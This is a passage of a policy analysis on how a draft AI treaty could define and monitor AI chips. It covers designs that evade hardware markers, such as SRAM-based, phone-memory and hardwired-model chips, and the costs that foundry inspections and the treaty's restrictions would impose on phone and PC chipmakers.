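| Huawei Ascend 950PR | 128 GB, probably similar to phone memory | In production | Possible, but slow memory is a handicap |
| Qualcomm AI200 | 768 GB of phone-type memory per card | First deployments due by the end of 2026 | Marketed for running models |
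| Intel Crescent Island | 160 to 480 GB of phone-type memory | Launch due in 2027 | Marketed for running models |
| Taalas HC1 | Weights fixed in the circuit | Demonstrator | None |

Nvidia's LPU, or language processing unit, comes from the start-up Groq, most of whose engineers now work for Nvidia. It keeps the model in SRAM, a fast memory on the processor die itself. According to Nvidia, each chip has 500 MB of SRAM with a bandwidth of 150,000 GB/s, nearly seven times Rubin's. But SRAM takes up a lot of space. It normally needs six transistors per bit, so 500 MB uses about 24 billion transistors, not counting the computing circuits.

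A model with 70 billion parameters, stored at 8 bits each, would fit on a single H100 but fill 140 LPUs. But even if the 140 LPUs worked one after another, they could read all the weights in 0.47 milliseconds. That would allow about 2,100 tokens per second for one user, compared with the H100's 48. In an August 2026 test, a system of LPUs produced 3,400 tokens per second with a model of 31 billion parameters, according to StorageReview's *NVIDIA Groq 3 LPX Enters Full Production*.

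Training the larger model takes about 16 bytes of memory per parameter, or 1,120 GB, which would require 14 H100s or 2,240 LPUs. ServeTheHome's *NVIDIA’s Groq 3 LPU Accelerators for Heterogeneous AI Compute* (2026) explains that Nvidia leaves training to its Rubin GPUs, which also read the users' prompts. LPUs could still speed up reinforcement learning, a kind of training that developers use for reasoning models. The model writes many answers, a program scores them, and the developer's chips adjust the weights. LPUs could write the answers while GPUs adjusted the weights.

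The memory marker misses the LPU. The American limit on total DRAM bandwidth would miss it too, because the chip uses SRAM instead. The matrix marker still catches it. More Than Moore reports in *NVIDIA Introduces Groq LP30 and LPX Nodes* that the chip can do 1,200 trillion 8-bit operations per second, which gives it a TPP of 9,600. Twenty-seven LPUs would exceed the draft treaty's limit on computing power. Samsung makes the chip, so inspectors who watched only TSMC would miss it.

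Regulators could add a limit on the bandwidth of on-chip memory, which would probably separate the LPU from Diamond Rapids, a general-purpose server processor that Intel (2026) presented in August. A capacity limit low enough to cover the LPU would also cover Diamond Rapids, which has up to 1.28 GB of on-chip memory, more than twice as much as the LPU.

The American company Cerebras also relies on SRAM, but its chip is a single piece of silicon more than 21 centimetres across, cut from a whole wafer. For training, Cerebras keeps the weights in a separate memory system and sends them to the chip layer by layer. It has trained models of up to 13 billion parameters this way. The memory marker misses this chip as well, but inspectors could easily tell it from a phone processor by its size.

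### Phone memory in AI chips

Huawei's Ascend 950PR is the most important AI chip without HBM so far. Epoch AI concludes from a purported photograph that the chip's memory modules sit too far from the processor dies to be HBM. Huawei probably avoided HBM because the Chinese memory maker CXMT could produce very little of it, but plenty of LPDDR, the type used in phones. Huawei reportedly planned to ship 750,000 of these chips in 2026, half of Epoch AI's estimate for Huawei's total output of AI chips. If those plans held, an inspector who looked only for HBM would have missed half of Huawei's AI chips that year.

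Huawei's 950PR has half the memory bandwidth of its predecessor, the 910C. Huawei therefore designed it for reading prompts, which depends more on computing speed than on memory bandwidth, and planned a version with HBM, the 950DT, for writing answers. The 950PR looks much like a gaming card on several measures.

| Measure | Huawei Ascend 950PR | Nvidia RTX 5090 |
|---|---|---|
| Memory bandwidth (GB/s) | 1,600 | 1,792 |
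| TPP | 8,000 | 6,704 |
| Performance density | 10 | 9 |
| Memory capacity (GB) | 128 | 32 |
| Data rate to other chips (GB/s) | up to 1,000 | 64 |

Any limit on memory bandwidth that caught the 950PR would also catch the RTX 5090. A limit on TPP could separate them only if it were set between 6,704 and 8,000, a narrow range that the next gaming card may well exceed. The rate at which a chip can send data to other chips is the best marker left, because gamers have no use for a card that can send 1,000 GB/s.

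Qualcomm's AI200 card uses a great deal of LPDDR in parallel. Qualcomm's product page, *AI200*, lists a total memory bandwidth of 414,000 GB/s for a rack of 56 cards. That is about 7,400 GB/s per card, more than twice the H100's. A rule based on total memory bandwidth would therefore still identify the AI200 as an AI chip, provided it counts every type of memory. Each card needs about a tenth of a second to read its whole memory once, four times as long as an H100, so it suits models that use only a fraction of their weights for each token.

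Intel's Crescent Island is harder to recognise. The air-cooled card draws 350 watts, less than an RTX 5090, and fits an ordinary server. According to Tom's Hardware's *Intel unveils Crescent Island, an inference-only GPU with Xe3P architecture*, its matrix units belong to the same family as those in Intel's laptop processors. Intel has not published its speed. If each of its 32 cores were as fast as each of the 20 in Intel's B580 gaming card, its TPP would be about 3,000, less than half that of the RTX 5090, though the cores are newer and could be faster. The large memory would be the clearest sign of the finished card's purpose, but the die might well pass for a gaming GPU at the foundry.

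Phone-type memory also undermines two of the methods that inspectors could use at the factory. X-raying packages for memory stacks would miss a chip with LPDDR, because it has no stacks beside the processor. Counting memory to find undeclared AI chips would also be difficult. An AI200 card uses as much LPDDR as 48 phones with 16 GB each, so a full rack uses as much as 2,688 phones. A thousand such racks would use as much as 2.7 million phones, which is less than 0.3% of the about one billion sold every year. To find that memory, inspectors would have to audit the memory supply of the whole phone industry.

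Qualcomm also plans to join processor circuits directly to stacked DRAM in the AI250, due in 2027. It calls this design High Bandwidth Compute. The circuits do simple calculations inside the stack and send only the results to the main processor. Qualcomm's *AI250* lists an "effective" bandwidth of 133,000 GB/s per card, but an inspector who measured the traffic between the stack and the main processor would see only a small part of that. It is also unclear whether the US control on HBM covers these stacks, because they both store and compute, and the control exempts packages whose dominant function is processing. Qualcomm (2026) has already announced a successor, the AI300.

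### Models fixed in the circuit

The Toronto start-up Taalas goes further and builds a model's weights into the chip. Its demonstrator, the HC1, can run only Llama 3.1 8B, an 8-billion-parameter model that Meta released in 2024. Taalas says the chip generates more than 17,000 tokens per second for each user. According to heise online's *AI inference cast in silicon*, it needs no HBM, liquid cooling or fast links to other chips.

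Each model needs its own chip, but Taalas changes only two of roughly 100 layers for each model, and a new version takes about two months, according to Futurum's *AMD Acquires Taalas to Advance AI Workload Optimization*. Size is the bigger restriction. The HC1 has an area of 815 square millimetres, close to the largest die a lithography machine can expose, so a model with 70 billion parameters would need nine chips at the same density. A planned second chip is for models of about 20 billion parameters, according to CBINEWS's *AMD收购Taalas* (2026).

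The HC1 can't train a model because its weights can't change, though users can add small adapters, extra sets of weights that slightly adjust the model's behaviour. The chip could produce large amounts of text for training other models, but only of the quality that an 8-billion-parameter model can write.

The matrix marker gives an uncertain result for the HC1. Producing 17,000 tokens per second with 8 billion parameters takes about 272 trillion operations per second. If the inputs have 8 bits, that is a TPP of about 2,200 and a performance density of 2.7, just outside entry 3A090. The true figures could be higher if the chip can serve several users at once. It is also debatable whether a circuit that always multiplies by the same number counts as a matrix unit. The foundry rule's cruder test works better because the chip's 53 billion transistors exceed every limit on the rule's schedule.

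Failing to detect such a chip would do little harm to a treaty that restricts training but lets people run existing models. It would do much more harm to a treaty that also controls which models people can run. The design may soon be common, because AMD agreed in August to buy Taalas and plans to combine Taalas's technology with its own AI chips (AMD, 2026).

### AI hardware in phones, laptops and cars

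Meanwhile, ordinary products are moving toward stacked memory, which leads to false alarms. HBM draws too much power for a phone, but memory makers are developing stacks that need less. In early 2025 Samsung described a stack for phones with a bandwidth of more than 200 GB/s, about four times that of an LPDDR5 module, and expected the first products in 2028. The Korean press reported that year that Apple was considering stacked memory for a 2027 iPhone, but Apple had not confirmed this.

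A memory stack with a bandwidth of 200 GB/s exceeds the US bandwidth density limit of 2 GB/s per square millimetre if it covers less than 100 square millimetres, a plausible size for phone memory. A treaty that copied this limit could therefore flag millions of phones. Total bandwidth would still distinguish these phones from AI chips, because an H100 has about 17 times as much. Counting the vertical connections might work too, because Samsung and SK hynix have described phone stacks that use copper posts or wires beside the dies instead of thousands of holes through them.

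Matrix units are spreading even to cheap computers. Wildcat Lake, Intel's processor for low-cost laptops, has them in its graphics circuits. It also has a neural processor rated at 17 trillion operations per second, which is a TPP of 136 if these are 8-bit operations. That is far below any threshold, but the A19 Pro, with an estimated TPP of 400, is closer. If the TPP of phone processors doubled every two years from 2025, it would reach 1,600 in 2029 and 4,800 in about 2032. A limit set at 1,600 today would then produce false alarms for new phones within a few years, though the export rules' exemption for chips not meant for data centres would protect them.

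The same chip may soon be used in both cars and data centres. In August 2025 Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, said the company would stop developing a separate chip for training. Tesla's planned AI5 and AI6 chips would run the software in its cars and robots, and Tesla could also put many of them on one board for data centres. Musk later said AI5 would not be available in large numbers until 2027.

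Tesla delivered about 1.6 million cars in 2025, slightly more than the number of AI chips Epoch AI expected Huawei to make in 2026. If every car had a chip that was also good for training, inspectors could not tell from the die which chips would go into cars. Classing the design as ordinary would miss the chips used in data centres, and classing it as an AI chip would bring every car under the rules. Only the finished products would differ, because a data-centre board joins many chips with fast links and a car has one or two. Inspectors would have to follow the chips from the foundry to the car factory and check that they were installed there.

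### Smaller dies

Huawei's 910C has two logic dies of about 665 square millimetres each. Its Ascend 950PR and 950DT each have two of about 400. Epoch AI thinks Huawei probably chose smaller dies to improve yield, the share of dies that work. Many of the 910C's dies came from TSMC, while Huawei now depends more on SMIC, whose process is less mature.

If defects fall randomly on a wafer, the share of dies without one is

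yield = e^(−D × A)

where D is the number of defects per square centimetre and A is the area of the die. Suppose D is 0.2. Then 26% of the larger dies would work and 45% of the smaller ones, so Huawei would get about 70% more usable silicon from each wafer.

| | Ascend 910C | Ascend 950 |
|---|---|---|
| Total area of logic dies (mm²) | 1,330 | 800 |
| TPP of the chip | 12,480 | 8,000 |
| TPP of one die | 6,240 | 4,000 |
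| Performance density | 9.4 | 10 |

The figures for the 910C assume SemiAnalysis's estimate of 780 trillion 16-bit operations per second. An inspector at the foundry sees single dies, and a TPP limit of 4,800 would catch a die from the 910C but miss one from the 950. Performance density hardly changed, so a die from the 950 still meets the US condition, which is a TPP of at least 1,600 and a density of at least 5.92. But the die is slightly smaller than Apple's M1 Max laptop processor, so a camera that photographed wafers would no longer be able to identify it by size.

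Density no longer identifies an AI chip when the die is so small that its TPP falls below 1,600. At the Ascend 950's density, that happens at 160 square millimetres. The US rule would still cover several smaller dies in one package because it adds up their TPP, but an inspector at the foundry would have to know beforehand that the dies would be packaged together. The design file could show this, since dies meant to work as one chip need wide connections along their edges.

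### Shorter numbers

Developers also keep using fewer bits for each number in their models to get more speed from each chip. TPP's correction for bit length is exact for the Ascend 950 but not for Nvidia's B300, a late version of Blackwell with extra 4-bit hardware.

| Chip | Number format | Trillion operations per second | TPP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950 | 8-bit | 1,000 | 8,000 |
| Ascend 950 | 4-bit | 2,000 | 8,000 |
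| Nvidia B300 | 8-bit | 4,500 | 36,000 |
| Nvidia B300 | 4-bit | 13,500 | 54,000 |

Correcting for bit length prevents some false alarms. Apple's rating for the neural engine in its phones rose from 17 trillion to 35 trillion operations per second between 2022 and 2023, probably because Apple began quoting 8-bit speeds instead of 16-bit ones. The engine's TPP rose only from 272 to 280.

But the correction also causes misses if short numbers work nearly as well as long ones. A chip with a TPP just under 1,600 can do 100 trillion 16-bit operations per second or 400 trillion 4-bit operations. If developers learn to train in 4 bits without much loss, the same exempt chip becomes up to four times as useful. DeepSeek already used 8-bit numbers for most of the calculations when it trained V3. The draft treaty's training limits count operations regardless of length, so switching to 8-bit numbers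 would cut the time 16 H100s need to reach 10²⁴ operations from two years to one.

Shorter number formats also weaken the memory marker. A model with 70 billion parameters takes up 70 GB at 8 bits per parameter but 35 GB at 4 bits, so any chip can read it in half the time. A chip limited to 2,500 GB/s of memory bandwidth can read the 4-bit model as fast as a 5,000 GB/s chip can read the 8-bit one.

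In the extreme case, a model needs no multiplication by its weights. Microsoft researchers showed in 2024 that language models can work with weights limited to −1, 0 and 1, so a chip only has to add, subtract or skip each input. TPP counts multiply-accumulates, and a chip built only for such models might not perform any. An inspector could still find the chip's large grids of adders in the design file, but the rule would need a new definition to count them.

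### Keeping a definition current

Because different designs escape different markers, a definition could use several alternative limits. A chip might count as an AI chip if it met any one of these conditions:

- memory bandwidth of at least 2,500 GB/s, for all DRAM together
- TPP of at least 4,800, with at least 200 GB/s to other chips in each direction
- TPP of at least 1,600, with at least 150 GB of memory

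The bandwidth condition covers the H100, Rubin and the AI200. The link condition covers the LPU and the Ascend 950PR but not the RTX 5090. The capacity condition covers Crescent Island if its TPP is near 3,000. It excludes the largest Mac Studio only because that computer's TPP is about 1,500, so a slightly faster successor would be wrongly included. The definition would still miss Nvidia's RTX PRO 6000 server card, which has only 96 GB of memory and slow links. It would probably miss the HC1 too. Inspectors at the foundry could apply the conditions only if they knew which memory the finished chip would use.

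Regulators can plan for steady trends by scheduling changes in advance, as the US foundry rule does for transistor counts. A schedule might double the TPP limits every two years to keep pace with phones. But better algorithms and shorter number formats let the same chip train a better model, which is a reason to lower the limits, and no schedule can follow both trends. A rising schedule would be less risky under the draft treaty because the treaty restricts research.

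When an unexpected chip design appears, someone has to change the definition. Scher and colleagues describe their numbers as best guesses and leave much of the detail, including the precise definition of an AI chip, to annexes. They compare this with nuclear inspections, whose details each country settles with the International Atomic Energy Agency outside the main treaty. The training thresholds could change after the agreement takes effect. A council would govern the agreement, initially with only the United States and China as members, partly to limit how many parties have to approve a change. But if both had to agree, either could delay a revision that hurt its own chipmakers.

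The Chemical Weapons Convention shows how long a revision can take. Its members can change the technical annexes, including the lists of controlled chemicals, without the ratifications that an amendment needs. They first changed the lists after the 2018 nerve-agent attack in Salisbury, England. The United States, Canada and the Netherlands proposed an addition in October 2018, and the change took effect 20 months later, in June 2020. The US government, acting alone, took about as long to restrict Nvidia's H20 chip. By comparison, Nvidia aims to release a new generation of AI chips every year.

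Members of the Montreal Protocol on ozone-depleting substances can vote to tighten the limits on substances already listed, and the change binds all of them, normally within about six months. Adding a new substance is slower because it takes an amendment that each country must ratify. A chip treaty with the same rules could quickly lower a TPP limit but would be slow to add a measure such as on-chip bandwidth. The drafters would do better to let the technical body add measures as well as change limits.

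The body could also rule on individual designs, since inspectors have to classify each one anyway. It would then use the numerical limits to choose which designs to examine, and its experts could class the LPU or the HC1 as an AI chip without waiting for a new formula. Chipmakers would have less certainty, because they would have to pay for a borderline design before they could be sure how the body would class it.

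## What monitoring would cost ordinary chipmaking

Makers of phone and PC chips would bear some of the cost of monitoring no matter how well a definition of AI chips keeps up with new designs. The amount depends partly on how much of the shared production is theirs.

### Volumes and capacity

Epoch AI estimated how much advanced chipmaking capacity the four largest designers of AI chips (Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon) used for those chips in 2025.

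| Input | World supply for 2025 chips | Share used by the four AI chip designers |
|---|---|---|
| 3- to 5-nanometre logic wafers | 3.2–3.5 million | About 12% |
| High-bandwidth memory | $31.6 billion | Over 90% |
| CoWoS packaging | 580,000–625,000 wafers | Over 90% |

Twelve per cent of the logic wafers is about 400,000 wafers. At 60 large dies each, they held 24 million dies, including faulty ones. Many AI chips use two dies, so the four companies probably got between 10 and 20 million chips. Phone makers sell about a billion phones a year, or 50 to 100 for every AI chip. For each wafer of AI dies, an inspector at these foundries would have seen about seven wafers of other chips.

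AI chips take a much larger share of the newer 3-nanometre lines. *The Great AI Silicon Shortage* (Chiam, Xie and Wang, 2026) estimated in March that AI hardware would use just under 60% of TSMC's 3-nanometre output in 2026 and 86% in 2027. These shares include the general-purpose processors and network chips in AI servers. Phone processors would still use 437,000 wafers in 2026, enough for about 260 million phones.

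Part of the change comes from phone companies moving to 2-nanometre production. SemiAnalysis estimates Apple's share of that node at 48%, and some dies in AMD's next AI chip also use it. Phone companies are expected to skip A16, a later TSMC node designed for high-performance computing. Inspectors would therefore see many phone chips on the 2-nanometre lines and hardly any on A16.

### Ordinary chips caught by mistake

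A test based on computing speed would rarely misclassify a phone processor as an AI chip. But the US foundry rule burdens makers of ordinary chips because it treats every advanced logic chip as an AI chip until a trusted company clears it.

The Semiconductor Industry Association (2025) asked for several exemptions. Its members account for more than 99% of American chip industry revenue, so it has a commercial interest in lighter rules, and it did not quantify the burdens it described. But several of its objections are about how factories work and make sense regardless of who raises them.

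The association wanted to exempt all chips with fewer than ten billion transistors. On TSMC's N3P node, that many transistors fit into about 45 square millimetres. The exemption would cover many small chips but not the A19 Pro or Xiaomi's XRING O1, which have roughly twice that many. The association argued that chips this small were unlikely to be used for AI training. But a designer could join several of them, and eight would have as many transistors as an H100. The association offered to exclude chips with HBM or an equivalent, such as direct connections between dies, from the exemption, which would remove most of that risk.

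The association also asked for an exemption for shared prototype wafers. Foundries let several customers try out designs on one wafer to split the cost, and each customer typically gets a few hundred dies. In case the regulator wanted a limit, it suggested 600 bare dies or ten wafers per customer in each run.

Six hundred dies make little difference to export controls, but they would matter under the treaty that Scher and colleagues drafted. If each die had just under 30 billion transistors and as much computing speed per transistor as an H100, together they would match about 220 H100s, 14 times what the treaty allows outside monitored facilities. Treaty inspectors would have to check these wafers, and small companies that rely on them for prototypes might have to wait longer.

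Foundries also make test chips to check their own processes, and may send them to a packaging company, which returns them. An export regulator could safely exempt these chips because no customer receives them. A treaty inspector who suspects the foundry itself would still have to look at them.

Another problem is the order of the paperwork. If the designer isn't approved or authorised, the foundry needs a statement about the finished chip from an approved packaging company before it can ship the wafers there. At that point, the packaging company can only describe the package it plans to make.

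The association also wanted the rule to exclude "dummy" transistors, which do no computing. Designers add them to even out the layout so that etching and polishing work uniformly across the die. The rule doesn't specify whether they count. Apple's M4 has 28 billion transistors, so an extra 8% would put a chip like it over the 30 billion limit.

The Bureau of Industry and Security does not appear to have granted the exemption for small chips in either of its 2026 amendments to the rule.

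The Bureau of Industry and Security expected the rule to add very little paperwork. It estimated 375 more licence applications a year, at 29.4 minutes each, and 1,704 other submissions taking 385 hours in total. The total is about 570 hours, roughly a third of one person's working year. The estimate covers the forms but not legal advice, lost orders or the wait for a licence. The bureau did not analyse the effect on small companies, because the law did not require it to.

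The number of applications is more informative than the hours. If each application were for a different TSMC product, they would cover about 3% of the nearly 12,000 products the company made in 2024, though a larger share of its advanced products. The bureau estimated the number when chips that failed the test needed a licence for every destination, so it may be lower now.

The US rule rarely covers ordinary chips by mistake, largely because foundries can rely on data from approved designers such as Apple and MediaTek. Treaty inspectors couldn't simply trust that data, but they would need to classify each design only once. The burden would probably fall mainly on companies that make prototypes, revise their designs often or produce chips close to a limit, such as those in fast gaming cards.

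### Secrets and delays at the foundry

To check a phone processor's design, inspectors may have to see details that its maker keeps from competitors. Under Article X of the treaty draft by Scher and colleagues, the technical body in charge of inspections must protect commercial secrets. But it must also give the United States and China all the information it receives or generates, and may not "filter or withhold" any. If inspectors kept a copy of Apple's design file, the Chinese government would be entitled to it, and Apple competes with the Chinese companies Huawei and Xiaomi. The US government would have the same right to any Huawei designs the inspectors kept.

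The draft protects AI developers more carefully than chip factories. Inspectors can review developers' training data only under supervision, with a log of who looked at what, and they may not take storage devices out of the building. The draft leaves the inspection methods for chip factories to an annex. The annex could copy these protections and let inspectors keep only digital fingerprints of design files. The technical body could then pass on very little, because it would have no copies of the designs.

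Monitoring would make TSMC's manufacturing secrets harder to protect. An inspector who spent months on the production line could learn which machines TSMC uses, in what order, and how many dies fail. This would help a competitor such as SMIC, or a country that planned to leave the treaty and make its own AI chips, so a leak could damage the treaty as well as TSMC. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that verification could leak sensitive information and that their agreement would impose costs on industry.

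Inspections would cause only small delays if the machines kept running. Epoch AI estimates that foundries make logic dies about 16 weeks before the finished chips ship. Holding wafers for two days would add about 2% to that time without reducing the number of chips made. A dispute over a new design would be more serious, especially if it delayed the processor for an autumn phone launch.

Stopping the machines for inspections would reduce output. IFP cites forecasts that TSMC's 3-nanometre lines will start 140,000 to 200,000 wafers a month by the end of 2026. Chiam and colleagues expected the lines to run above full capacity in the second half of that year, which would leave no room to catch up. If inspections cut output by 1%, TSMC would lose 1,400 to 2,000 wafers a month. If phone customers bore the whole loss, they would get roughly a million fewer processors a month. That might well happen,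 because Chiam and colleagues say TSMC gives AI customers priority over consumer electronics.

### Separate plants, or inspections only at packaging

TSMC could reduce the burden by making AI chips in separate plants. Inspectors could then watch every step at those plants without seeing a phone company's designs. Scher and colleagues mention a similar approach in nuclear inspections, where the International Atomic Energy Agency publishes guidelines for designing facilities that are easier and cheaper to inspect.

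Plants that made only phone chips would still need some monitoring, because they could switch to AI chips. TSMC has said that its 5-, 4- and 3-nanometre nodes share 85–90% of their tools, according to IFP. Inspectors could count and photograph the wafers at these plants and ask for a design file only if something looked wrong.

Separate plants would also make TSMC less flexible. Chiam and colleagues report that the company has moved some production steps to other plants to get more 3-nanometre wafers out of its existing lines. Strict separation would limit such moves, and if demand for one kind of chip fell, machines could sit idle while customers for the other kind waited.

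Monitoring only HBM and advanced packaging would spare phone production almost entirely. The four AI chip designers used more than 90% of both in 2025, and phone processors normally need neither. Inspectors would have to visit companies besides TSMC, because ASE, SPIL and Amkor can also do this kind of packaging and Intel has its own method. Memory plants make HBM and phone memory on shared lines, but inspectors could start with the finished HBM stacks.

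The saving would mean missing more AI chips, such as those whose dies are sent to a secret packaging plant and those that use phone-type memory.

As a compromise, inspectors could examine packaging closely and do only simple checks at the foundry. They could photograph all wafers, compare the number of large dies with the number of declared AI chips, and take a few small dies to a laboratory. Phone companies would have to reveal their order volumes and the layouts of the sampled dies. Competitors can already study those layouts by opening a phone, though only after it goes on sale. Phone companies would reveal much less this way than by giving inspectors every design file, and large AI dies would still be hard to hide.

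### Restrictions on chips that nobody mistakes for AI chips

Parts of the treaty draft restrict ordinary chips even when inspectors classify them correctly. Article II defines advanced computer chips as those made on the 28-nanometre node or a newer one. Foundries introduced that node around 2011, so the definition covers the processors in nearly all new phones and many chips in cars, televisions and internet routers. Taken literally, it also covers ordinary DRAM, which memory makers now produce on finer processes. The US foundry rule is narrower because it starts at 16/14 nanometres and applies only to logic chips.

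Under Article VI, members may sell non-AI advanced chips, or the equipment to make them, to countries outside the agreement only if the technical body authorises and tracks the sale. The draft includes a presumption that the body will refuse sales of AI chips to these countries, but no presumption for other chips. Members can trade non-AI chips freely among themselves.

The draft doesn't specify whether selling a phone counts as transferring the chips inside it. If it counts, every iPhone sold in a non-member country would need authorisation. If it doesn't count, phone companies could still have trouble sending processors to assembly plants in those countries. Apple, for example, assembles many iPhones in India and would need authorisation to send chips there if India didn't join.

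The cost would therefore depend on how many countries joined. Scher and colleagues expect the United States and China to attract nearly all other states. This restriction would affect few sales if they did, but it could affect most of the world's phone market if membership grew slowly. The Semiconductor Industry Association says that roughly 70% of the American industry's revenue comes from customers abroad, though some of them are in China.

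The rules on equipment could affect phone chips even if every country joined. Moving AI chip manufacturing equipment within or between member countries requires the whole executive council, initially the United States and China, to agree. The draft defines this equipment as machines used to make, test or package AI chips, and its examples include lithography and etching machines, which are also needed to make phone chips.

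The draft also lets members freely transfer equipment for non-AI chips, so the outcome depends on how officials classify a machine that could make both kinds. If they classify it by what it can make, China could block a lithography machine for an American phone-chip plant, and the United States could block one for a Chinese plant. If they classify it by what its owner plans to make, phone-chip plants could expand freely, but one of them might later switch to AI chips.

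Taiwan's status adds to the difficulty. Under the draft, members would by default refuse to sell AI chip manufacturing equipment to non-members. If the Netherlands joined and Taiwan counted as a non-member, ASML might be unable to supply TSMC, which makes most of the world's advanced phone processors. Scher and colleagues suggest that Taiwan could accept the agreement's rules and inspections without formally joining, as it does with the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. The treaty would then have to state clearly that Taiwan counts as a member for equipment sales.

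Article VIII restricts research on "advancements in the fabrication of AI-relevant chips or chip components". New process nodes are used for both AI chips and phone processors, so if the treaty froze this research, phone companies would also go without faster and more efficient processors. The technical body could allow the work under monitoring instead of prohibiting it. Scher and colleagues hope the research restrictions will have "negligible collateral damage outside of AI", but that seems unlikely for chip fabrication unless most of the work can continue.

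Monitoring this research could also involve many people. Scher and colleagues estimate that the main AI hardware companies have about a million employees, though perhaps only a few thousand are crucial researchers. They suggest monitoring the companies as a cheaper alternative to monitoring individuals.

A country that left the treaty would have to give up its "advanced computer chip manufacturing equipment" or make it permanently unusable. Under the 28-nanometre definition, this would also shut down much of its production of phone and car chips.

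Scher and colleagues' claim that spillover would be small covers only the monitoring of AI chip production, not these restrictions. The same notes to Article VI present the right to make and own chips as an incentive to join, so some of the burden on non-members is intentional. For phone-chip makers in member countries, the rules on equipment and research could easily cost more than the inspections.

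### Tracking AI chips or halting their production

The draft allows AI chip production to continue wherever inspectors can track the chips, but lets the executive council cap the yearly total. Scher and colleagues also discuss a complete ban on new AI chips as a fallback if tracking fails. A ban would reduce the risk of diversion, but it would also prevent the permitted uses of those chips.

Making fewer AI chips would free a great deal of capacity for other products. Chiam and colleagues calculate that a quarter of the 3-nanometre wafers meant for phones in 2026 could instead produce about 700,000 Rubin GPUs. That is only about six GPUs per wafer, so the estimate presumably allows for faulty dies and the other chips in each Rubin system. Giving up 700,000 Rubins would therefore free enough wafers for about 65 million phone processors.

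Phone companies might not want that many, because high memory prices were already reducing demand for phones in 2026. They would gain more from cheaper memory. Chiam and colleagues estimate that a gigabyte of HBM takes about three times as much wafer capacity as a gigabyte of ordinary DRAM, and nearly four times as much with HBM4. The wafer capacity used for one Rubin's 288 GB could therefore produce enough ordinary DRAM for roughly 50 to 70 phones with 16 GB each.

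Their figures imply that HBM accounts for about 9% of DRAM demand in 2026, measured in bits. If memory makers converted all their HBM capacity to ordinary memory, they could produce roughly 30–40% more of it. The conversion would take time, and the equipment for stacking dies would have little other use.

A ban would relieve a shortage that is already hurting other chip customers. IFP cites reports that Nvidia cancelled its new gaming GPUs for 2026 and planned to cut production of some existing ones by 30–40% to free up memory for AI chips. Competition from AI chips may therefore cost makers of ordinary products far more than well-run inspections would.

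In the long run, a ban could slow ordinary chipmaking. AI chips have driven most of TSMC's recent growth, and their buyers help pay for new plants. SemiAnalysis says that for more than a decade, Apple was the only company able to prepay for TSMC's newest capacity on a large scale, and that Nvidia can now do so too. Without Nvidia's AI revenue, TSMC would probably build new plants and develop new nodes more slowly. Memory makers would also lose most of the market for HBM, and the extra supply of ordinary DRAM would lower its price.

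False alarms would also do much more harm under a ban. If a tracking system wrongly classed the RTX 5090 as an AI chip, Nvidia could keep making it but would face extra paperwork and have fewer potential buyers. Under a ban, the same mistake would end production of the card. Because the card shares its die with the RTX PRO 6000, regulators would have to stop production of both cards or let the foundry keep making a die that can also go into AI servers.
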